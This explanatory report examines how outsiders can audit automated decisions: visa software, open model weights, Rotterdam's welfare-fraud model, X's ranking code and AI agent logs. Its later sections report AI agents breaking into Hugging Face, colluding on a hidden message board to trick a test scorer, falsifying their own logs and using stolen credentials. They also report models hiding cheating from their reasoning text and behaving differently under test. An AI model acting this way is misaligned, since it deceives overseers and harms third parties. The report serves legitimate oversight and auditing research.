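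To study the applicants' side, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from June 2021 to September 2025 on five forums about immigration to Canada. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics by similarity of meaning. Three topics, containing about 5% of the posts, were specifically about temporary visas, and the researchers read and coded those posts by hand.

One person asked about a friend whom Canada had refused a transit visa. The friend had a layover of about four hours on the way to Japan and had declared C$1,500 for it. The refusal letter called the friend's finances "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". "Is this not enough?" the person asked, adding that the friend had more money for the rest of the trip but thought the form asked only about the layover. The letter didn't state whether the officer wanted more money for the layover or proof of money for the whole journey.

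| What applicants wanted to know | What the official documents disclose |
|---|---|
| How much money is enough? | No amount; officers decide on refusals |
| Does a US visa speed things up? | The software sorts by complexity, but the documents give little detail on the facts it uses |
| Does nationality matter? | Very little on nationality; the bias testing they mention concerns gender |
| How long will my application take? | The software should speed up routine cases, but there is no forecast for an individual |

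Applicants understood part of the process. They knew from their letters which general requirement they had failed, and they knew the official processing time was only a rough guide. They advised each other to show proof of property, a letter from an employer and a clear reason to return home. This advice fits the stated grounds for refusal, though nobody outside the department can confirm how much any of it helps.

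Some of the applicants' reasoning was poor. One took the official processing time to be an average and assumed that an ordinary visa would take half as long, which doesn't follow. Another had waited 270 days when the published figure was around 400, and other readers could easily give that single case too much weight. In most cases the researchers could not tell whether a guess was right, because they had no access to the true criteria either. Applicants with unusual circumstances, such as the Afghan in Kuwait who asked whether to apply alone or with a spouse and children, would also find fewer similar cases to compare with their own than people in common circumstances would.

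Das and colleagues conclude that the official documents help auditors more than applicants. Their comparison supports this, but it covers only a small group of people who chose to post on Reddit, and deleted posts are missing. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the software had handled any particular poster's application. Some of the posts they quote are about other matters, such as a work permit.

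Applicants seldom mentioned the software. They asked about refusals and delays, and the software could have affected only the delays. Someone might therefore have learned from a more detailed account of the decision tree why a simple application moved faster than theirs. The traveller with the four-hour layover could have learned what was wrong with C$1,500 from one more sentence in the refusal letter, but not from such an account, because an officer had made that decision.

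## Open model weights: who can study them and what they learn

Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders a working copy of the system on which they can test their own cases, which Canada's visa applicants never had. Alibaba, Z.ai and many other companies already let anyone download their language models, although no law requires it. Nobody can read the weights like a document, so people learn from them by running experiments, which takes equipment and training. One of the few models that journalists have taken apart and explained to a general audience was much smaller than these language models, and Rotterdam used it to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations.

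### From a file of numbers to an experiment

A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Someone reading one weight a second without stopping would need about 2,200 years to finish and still couldn't predict any of the model's answers, because a weight such as 0.0137 affects the output only in combination with billions of others.

Researchers study a model's weights by running the model. It converts a question into lists of numbers called activations and transforms them in a series of layers before producing each word of its answer. Unlike the weights, the activations change with each question. A customer of an AI company sees only the words, but someone with the weights can also record the activations, alter them partway through, or retrain the model.

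| Task | Hardware for 70 billion weights | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Question the model through the developer's service | A laptop | Basic programming |
| Run a private copy | Two data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each, or one if software compresses the weights to about 35 GB | Installing and configuring specialist software |
| Record or alter activations | The same chips, plus storage | Machine-learning research |
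| Train a small add-on | A few such chips | Machine-learning engineering and a good set of examples |
| Retrain every weight | More than 1,000 GB of chip memory | An experienced engineering team |

Training a small add-on, rather than all of a model's weights, makes retraining feasible for a university group. One layer might contain a grid W of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or about 67 million. Researchers can leave W unchanged and train two thin grids, B (8,192 by 64) and A (64 by 8,192), which together hold about 1 million numbers. The model then uses W + BA in place of W.

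Simple testing is cheap and doesn't require the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai charges $1.40 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to its GLM-5.3 model and $4.40 per million tokens the model writes. A thousand test conversations with 2,000 tokens in each direction would cost $11.60. A private copy matters more to a tester who wants to hide the questions from the developer, or who needs exactly the same model a year later.

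The download leaves out most of the model's history. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, and nobody can recover a list of the training documents from the weights. The download also leaves out any instructions a business adds when it deploys the model. A bank might tell its assistant never to mention a rival's cheaper loan, and a researcher testing the same weights at home would see no sign of this. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so a copy that a scammer has used for a year is identical to a fresh download.

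### Searching a model for a planted secret

Researchers can test whether access to a model's internals helps by hiding something in a model and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to conceal that goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that searched for the goal found it. That result is encouraging, but one contest between four teams can't separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, and researchers can't repeat it with people who already know the answer.

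Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start fresh each time. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

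| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated writing of the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Open weights may help even an investigator who never looks at the model's internal activations. The investigator can give the model a fragment of text to continue outside any conversation (text completion), force it to begin its answer with chosen words (prefilling), or have it write the user's side of the conversation. An ordinary chat window doesn't offer these options, and *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) counts writing part of the user's turn among the "non-standard" kinds of access. Anyone who holds the weights can use all three methods without asking permission.

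Tools that did use activations produced mixed results. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a list of activations into a small number of recurring patterns that researchers can try to label. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts. With the autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because patterns related to government and regulation prompted it to ask about those topics. With automated prefilling, it succeeded in 15.

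Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The agent discovered this when it had the model write the user's side of the conversation and the model repeatedly generated users who worked at Anthropic. None of the activation tools helped the agent find this behavior.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. To steer a model towards honesty, researchers subtract its activations for dishonest answers from those for honest ones, then add the difference. If the activations were (2, 5) for honest answers and (1, 1) for dishonest ones, they would add (1, 4). In *AuditBench*, models steered this way often claimed faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those claims.

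How useful these tools were also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. In the easiest group, the five activation tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. Haiku 4.5 often ignored useful evidence, so a more capable agent might use the same tools better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop by themselves.

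Experts have difficulty too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team with access to five models' internals misjudged most of them. By late 2026, interpretability research, the study of what happens inside models, had given skilled investigators useful leads but could not produce an explanation of a whole model that a reader could check.

### What open models have taught researchers

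Open weights have helped researchers study Chinese censorship. When DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, a user can't tell whether the refusal comes from the model or from a filter that the company runs around it. A researcher who runs the weights privately bypasses any such filter, so any refusal that remains must come from the model.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Naseh and colleagues, who compared DeepSeek's online service with local copies. They found that censorship in the R1 model persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its answers. This suggests that DeepSeek built at least some of the censorship into the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that other groups then changed the behaviour. One group identified and removed the weights most closely associated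 with censorship, and reported that the model then answered political questions while keeping most of its other abilities. These groups needed the weights to find the source of the refusals and remove them, although anyone could discover the refusals by typing a question.

Weights also let outsiders check a developer's research methods. Anthropic had used steering to suppress a model's awareness that it was being tested, to see whether it then behaved worse. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tried this method on the open model GLM-5. Steering based on unrelated material, such as where someone had placed a book, changed how often the model resorted to blackmail as much as steering against test awareness did. So a change in behaviour after steering doesn't prove that the model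 had been behaving well only because it noticed the test.

By contrast, a striking recent discovery about an open model came from reading what it wrote. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that its actions might affect how training shaped later models. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reviewing transcripts of routine tests at the safety company Apollo Research. A model that reasons this way could behave well during training to keep bad goals, although GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted.

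Anyone who could see the model's written reasoning could have made this discovery without the weights. Researchers also couldn't determine from the weights how the habit arose. Højmark and Newman suspect it developed as the model learned to earn rewards, and they want outsiders to examine models throughout training. Z.ai published only the finished model, so researchers can't study the earlier stages.

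Most tests of what open models can do also need only ordinary access. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 did much worse than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a programming test whose questions had not leaked into training data. Irregular, a security testing firm, found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage cyberattacks and that it broke its instructions in separate tests, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

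Outside tests matter because developers choose how to run their own. Z.ai says on its *GLM-5.3* page that it replaced some of the anti-cheating checks in standard coding tests because those checks could reject valid answers. The change may be sensible, but because the weights are open, anyone can repeat the tests under the original rules, even if Z.ai withdraws its online service.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

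From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model that the consultancy Accenture had helped build to score about 30,000 welfare recipients for the risk that they had broken the rules. Each year the city selected the people with the highest scores for investigation, an average of 1,000. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, but investigators visited others at home, where they looked through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

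To examine a system like this from the inside, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries and contacted dozens of cities. Only Rotterdam handed over its model. The city first sent the source code, a list of variables, performance evaluations and its handbook for data scientists. It released the trained model after about a year of further negotiation.

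Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of it instead. When the journalists inspected the code behind the charts, they found that the city had accidentally included the individual records, without names. It took the journalists nearly two years to get the material.

The model had 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, and drew on 315 variables. A determined person could read 4,500 questions in a day. But they would struggle to learn how being a woman affected the score, because each answer determines which question comes next. Lighthouse Reports therefore used an experiment. It scored everyone in the training data as a man, scored them all again as a woman, and left everything else the same. If gender made no difference, the results would satisfy this equation:

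P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

Here d = 1 means a high-risk score, G is the person's gender, and C is everything else about them. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to receive a high-risk score, and people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely as people with good Dutch.

Lighthouse Reports and WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) turned such results into a story about two imaginary people, one of them a single mother called Sara. It started with a typical 30-year-old man from Rotterdam and changed one detail at a time until his profile matched Sara's. Anyone above about 27,000th place in the model's ranking was at risk of an investigation.

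| Profile | Places moved | Position among 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical man | – | 16,815 |
| Now a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| With two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

A reader can follow this without knowing what a decision tree is. The separate steps are less exact than they look, because being single might add more or fewer places if it were counted before the children. But the order doesn't affect the comparison between the typical man and Sara.

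The article also explained that the software recorded any caseworker comment as 1 and a blank as 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" and "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect on the score. Half the people in the data had the code 0 for their native language, and the city didn't know what that code meant. Readers could judge whether this was a sound basis for searching someone's home.

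### How well journalists read the Rotterdam model

The journalists could not show that the model was wrong about any particular group, because the city would not disclose which people in the data had actually broken the rules. Women might have received higher scores because investigators had found more violations among them, or because past investigations had targeted them unfairly. The training data was also a poor sample of welfare recipients. About half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with around 21% in random checks, and it contained only 52 people under 27 when a representative sample would have had about 880.

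Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection, although Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, called it "essentially random guessing". If random checks find a violation in 21 cases out of 100, checks guided by the model might find about 32. This is better than chance but still a weak basis for intrusive investigations.

Other journalists misreported the findings. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, wrote that Rotterdam had used the model to deny tens of thousands of people benefits. The city used the model to choose whom to investigate, and officials decided what happened to their benefits. Feathers reports on such systems for a living, so readers who learned about the model second-hand could easily have made the same mistake.

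Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after a critical outside review, more than a year before the journalists published, so their stories did not stop it. The Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an official Dutch record, says that the city later gave up developing a replacement because it could not rule out bias. In November 2023 the organisation Algorithm Audit presented the Dutch digital minister with proposed standards for choosing which benefit recipients to re-examine. Leiden University's *Algoprudence* (2023) reports that the Rotterdam model prompted this advice but does not say whether the stories did.

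The register also shows why access to the model matters, because a resident who relied on it would have wrongly believed that the algorithm did not use age. Its English translation, last updated in July 2024, states that the algorithm does not process information, such as age, that could lead directly to discrimination. But Lighthouse Reports had the list of variables, which included age, and the city's own evaluations ranked age as by far the most important.

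People the model flagged before 2021 got this explanation years too late to use it in an interview with an investigator. It could still help others question similar systems, and Lighthouse Reports has continued the work. In its later analysis of Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model, Lighthouse reports that France's social security agency had never audited its algorithm for bias.

### X's ranking code

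X, formerly Twitter, has published the code that ranks posts in its users' feeds more than once, with less to show for it. In the version from March 2023, software estimated how likely a user was to respond to a post in various ways, multiplied each probability by a fixed weight, and added the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

*X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* describes an earlier formula in which a reply that the post's author engaged with had a weight of 75 and a report had a weight of about −369. A 1% chance of such a reply would add 0.75 to a post's score, and a 0.2% chance of a report would subtract 0.74. The formula is simple enough to explain to most users. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, an expert used it to advise users that they could improve their feeds by marking posts as "not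 interested", because such negative feedback counted heavily.

That advice depended on the published numbers, which the company changed soon after the release. No one could check how it estimated the probabilities, either. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, noted that the release lacked the data, model weights and other important details.

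X published new code on 20 January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) describes the release as the complete source code for the "For You" feed. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) says the release covered only parts of the system, and the researchers Engadget interviewed thought it was of little use for understanding how X works.

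A further release on 15 May showed that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, had replaced most of the hand-written rules of 2023, so the code now explains less than it did. The code still multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds the results, and reports, blocks and mutes count against a post. But the transformer learns how to make the predictions from users' behaviour, so someone who reads only the code can't tell why it predicts that people will like one post and report another. A researcher with Rotterdam's code but not its trained model would have had a similar problem.

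The code still interests people who want to reach a larger audience. The guide to the May release is meant to explain what it means for anyone "trying to be seen on the platform". An ordinary user who wonders why a particular post appeared would also need to know what X had recorded about them.

### Who downloads open models

Most of the evidence on open language models concerns businesses and developers who want to use them. In *Two Loops* (2026), Luong writes that other people have uploaded more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to Hugging Face. Luong attributes the popularity of Chinese models partly to low prices, and argues that wide adoption leads to improvements that attract more users. In late 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models on the site came from Chinese laboratories, according to longform.social.

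These figures are weak evidence of understanding. A company that retrains Qwen on its customer-service records produces a derivative, but it may learn nothing about why Qwen behaves as it does. Downloads are an even rougher measure, because one company's servers can fetch the same model many times. Britain's government made a similar mistake when it treated views of a web page as evidence of armchair auditors.

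Members of Congress have looked into why American companies use Chinese models. Two Republican committee chairmen first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). In their July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledge that such models can be capable, cheaper and easier to customise.

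According to the letter, these reasons apply to both large technology firms and start-ups. The chairmen are more concerned with the risks to national security, cybersecurity and the economy. The House Committee on Homeland Security says their investigation covers companies that build Chinese models into consumer platforms, business software, and systems with access to sensitive commercial or personal data.

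Customers may benefit from lower prices or better software without knowing which model a company uses. A much smaller group of specialists does the research on censorship and hidden behaviour, and most other people will hear about it from them.

### The case for and against mandatory release

Developers can't take back weights after publishing them. If people misuse a closed model, its developer can block accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model. Z.ai can publish a safer version of GLM-5.3, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its restrictions. Researchers removed DeepSeek's censorship this way, and similar methods can remove safeguards that protect the public.

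Cybersecurity has made this objection more urgent. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but did not work on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so they have an interest in the comparison. They concede that the same abilities can help people who defend computer systems. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by roughly two weeks because of the cyber risk.

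Supporters of openness can reply that when a model is closed, everyone else has to take its developer's word. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* reports that before a model's release, outside auditors can generally only send it prompts. They can't tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from a filter, and the developer can change either one after the audit. A company that knows about a serious fault may also prefer not to disclose it.

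The experiments support giving auditors more access, but they don't show that everyone needs a copy of the weights. An auditor could run text completion or record activations on a developer's own computers, under supervision. That would avoid a public release, although the public would have to trust whoever chose the auditor. *AuditBench* is an argument for some voluntary openness, because its 56 test models could be created and shared only after Meta had published Llama's weights.

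The case for mandatory release is stronger for models like Rotterdam's. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor quoted by Feathers, argues that a government that uses a system to take away someone's liberty or property should have to disclose the system's input variables and how it weighs them. A fraud model can't help anyone write a computer virus, and although some people might try to manipulate their scores, they can't change their age, which mattered most in Rotterdam. The training data is harder to publish safely. Rotterdam's records had no names, but someone who knew a neighbour's age, district and number of children might have been able to identify that neighbour's record.

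## AI agent logs: who can reconstruct what happened

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The agents' logs contain more text than one person could read in a working life. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the logs. Their report is good evidence on who can reconstruct such an event, because it describes what they found, what they got wrong and what they could not publish.

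### What an agent's log contains

An agent's log usually has four kinds of entry. The examples below come from a made-up job in which a company asks an agent to fix a program that prints the wrong date.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Fix the date error. Don't change the tests." |
| Reasoning text | "The test may expect the wrong format. Check it first." |
| Tool call | Open the file of tests |
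| Result | The contents of the file |

Reasoning text, also called the chain of thought, is what the model writes to itself before it acts. A tool call is a command to other software, and the result is what the software sends back. The agent then writes more reasoning and makes another call, sometimes thousands of times. Without the reasoning text, a reader of this log would know that the agent had opened the tests but not whether it was looking for the error or for a way to cheat.

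Even a complete log can mislead someone who doesn't know the circumstances. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anyone reading the logs who trusted those instructions would mistake the real break-ins for exercises.

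### What OpenAI gave the investigators

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. Two of the three came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

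OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them apart, but the agents found a place in shared software where they could leave each other messages. The investigators received 1.2 million entries from this message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts, each the log of one agent, including its original reasoning text.

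Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million tokens (about 2.25 million words), someone reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one transcript and about a century of full-time work to read them all.

The investigators received this material in stages. On the first visit they had about 80 transcripts, and later about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, which it chose by searching for the message board's name.

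The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them. They estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of what agents did on the board from 7 to 13 July. The larger set also changed their findings, because they did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own logs.

The team used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts. The model went through the whole set twelve times, looking each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people, and rating each example from 1 to 5. Other agents summarised the results and suggested passages for the investigators to read themselves. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The computing would have cost about $400,000, but OpenAI provided it free.

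### What the investigators concluded

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that agent.

The agents also developed rules for claiming, pausing and vetoing work, although one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest. One of them received a message containing "YES_if_you_accept_permadeath", allowing it to try an experiment that would probably ruin its own task.

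The evidence for coordination is strong because the investigators could trace a message from the agent that wrote it to those that read and acted on it. Motive was harder to establish. In July, The Decoder reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. METR's conclusion rests partly on labels that GPT-5.6 Sol assigned to 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the table shows the main ones.

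| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The gap between 97 and 89 is small, especially since the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked curiosity about the scorer for about 60% and interest in solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators say these motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another's records to learn about the scorer. Curiosity about the scorer was probably the most common motive, but the earlier account had some basis.

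Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited what they did for ethical reasons. The investigators found no agent that tried to tell a human.

### Errors in the record and in the reading

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts because of the published paper on ExploitGym, so they worked hard on ways to make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, but the paper's description of it still changed what went into the logs.

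At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain false entries that agents created deliberately. In one, the agent appears to run a command that prints the word "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". A tamper-evident log would have preserved that false result. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments like this one, but they can't rule out subtler ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol also made mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its search for falsified entries missed one that the investigators already knew about. METR expects that other errors remain, and thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of them.

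The investigators also worry that the models interpreting the logs made the agents seem more honest, or better organised, than they were. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The model that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second model, asked to review the summary, suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the plan.

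A search of the transcripts found only rare and weak attempts to deceive people, but the model that did the searching might have labeled stronger ones acceptable. The figures for how many agents took part are therefore more reliable than the findings about deception.

### What the public received

People could learn about the break-in second-hand in several ways. OpenAI and the investigators both published reports on 26 August, which ran to 37 and 91 pages respectively, according to Fortune (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, condensed the longer one into a five-minute summary. In September, METR's president testified about the incident to a US Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

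Readers could not learn what happened first-hand because OpenAI did not let the investigators publish the transcripts. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning text. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and a description of how it trained the main model. It said this was to protect intellectual property, which is believable because long passages of a model's reasoning could help a rival train a similar one. The public report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

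The limits on what the investigators could ask were probably a bigger loss to the public. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not cover whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had developed in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in May and that they went on breaking into its own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either. They also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down.

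OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* discusses why the safeguards failed, but the outside investigators did not see it before publication and did not check its claims. Readers can therefore learn from the investigators how the agents divided up their work, but must rely on OpenAI's account of whether the company could have stopped them.

The investigators took no payment, but they admit they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

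### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its risk reports and shows METR a fuller one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards.

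The reviewers saw examples that the public could not, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version of its report suggested. A careful reader of only the public version could have come away too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. However, the reviewers had only the company's report, not the underlying logs.

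METR had much better access for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

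METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If AI is already speeding up AI research, this reason concerns safety as well as profit. But a company also benefits from keeping unflattering evidence private, and outsiders can't judge which motive explains a particular redaction. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

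METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions more serious, because readers must trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and other experts can't examine the same material and reach their own conclusions.

Readers of the public version can miss information that is in the private one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used the private figures to calculate that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but a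 reader could just as well have taken it to mean 1.3.

This uncertainty affected a safety judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The finding lost qualifications as it spread. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave the range of 1.3 to 3 but called it a confidence interval, although METR had said only that those numbers would not surprise it. Readers can correct such errors by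 reading METR's post, but they have no similar way to check how METR weighed the hidden evidence.

Redaction can be lighter than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, none of them had removed anything important to its conclusions. That report dealt with the risk of agents escaping their developers' control, though, and evidence about how fast a company is improving its models is probably more valuable to its rivals.

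### Whether reasoning text gives the real reason

METR's account of motive depends on what the agents wrote before they acted, and models sometimes leave out what influenced them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions, then repeating the questions with a hint pointing to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

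A harder task may force a model to write down more of its plan, because it must track many steps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had little apparent reason to disguise their reasoning. They tried to falsify their actions and results but did not appear to try to alter their written thoughts, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning text. So the reasoning text is probably better evidence here than the experiment with hints suggests, though it is still the agents' own account.

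Training can make a model's reasoning text a less reliable record of its intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A company that expected to publish its agents' reasoning would be tempted to train away embarrassing passages, which might hide the behaviour without ending it. Future models may also learn from published investigations that people read this text. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report disclosed that training had exposed reasoning text to grading, "quite a lot" in his words.

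Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and most of the logs that outsiders see come from tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they recognised the test. Both organisations had studied the incident closely, so a member of the public with the same transcripts would be unlikely to settle the question.

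### Logs of private conversations

The Hugging Face logs mostly record exchanges between programs. Logs from ordinary use are full of people's medical worries, work documents and quarrels, which is a strong reason not to publish them. A copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI has tested who else may see such logs.

In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing details that identified the users. OpenAI objected that 99.99% had nothing to do with the case, and wanted to search for the relevant ones and hand over only those. The court thought that conversations without any copied articles could matter too, because OpenAI's defence of fair use depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

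A protective order restricts the conversations to people working on the lawsuit, mainly the publishers' lawyers and the experts they hire. The newspaper's reporters can't search them for stories, and the public can't read them. This protects users only partly, because someone who asked ChatGPT how to complain about the only dentist on a small island would be easy to identify even without a name.

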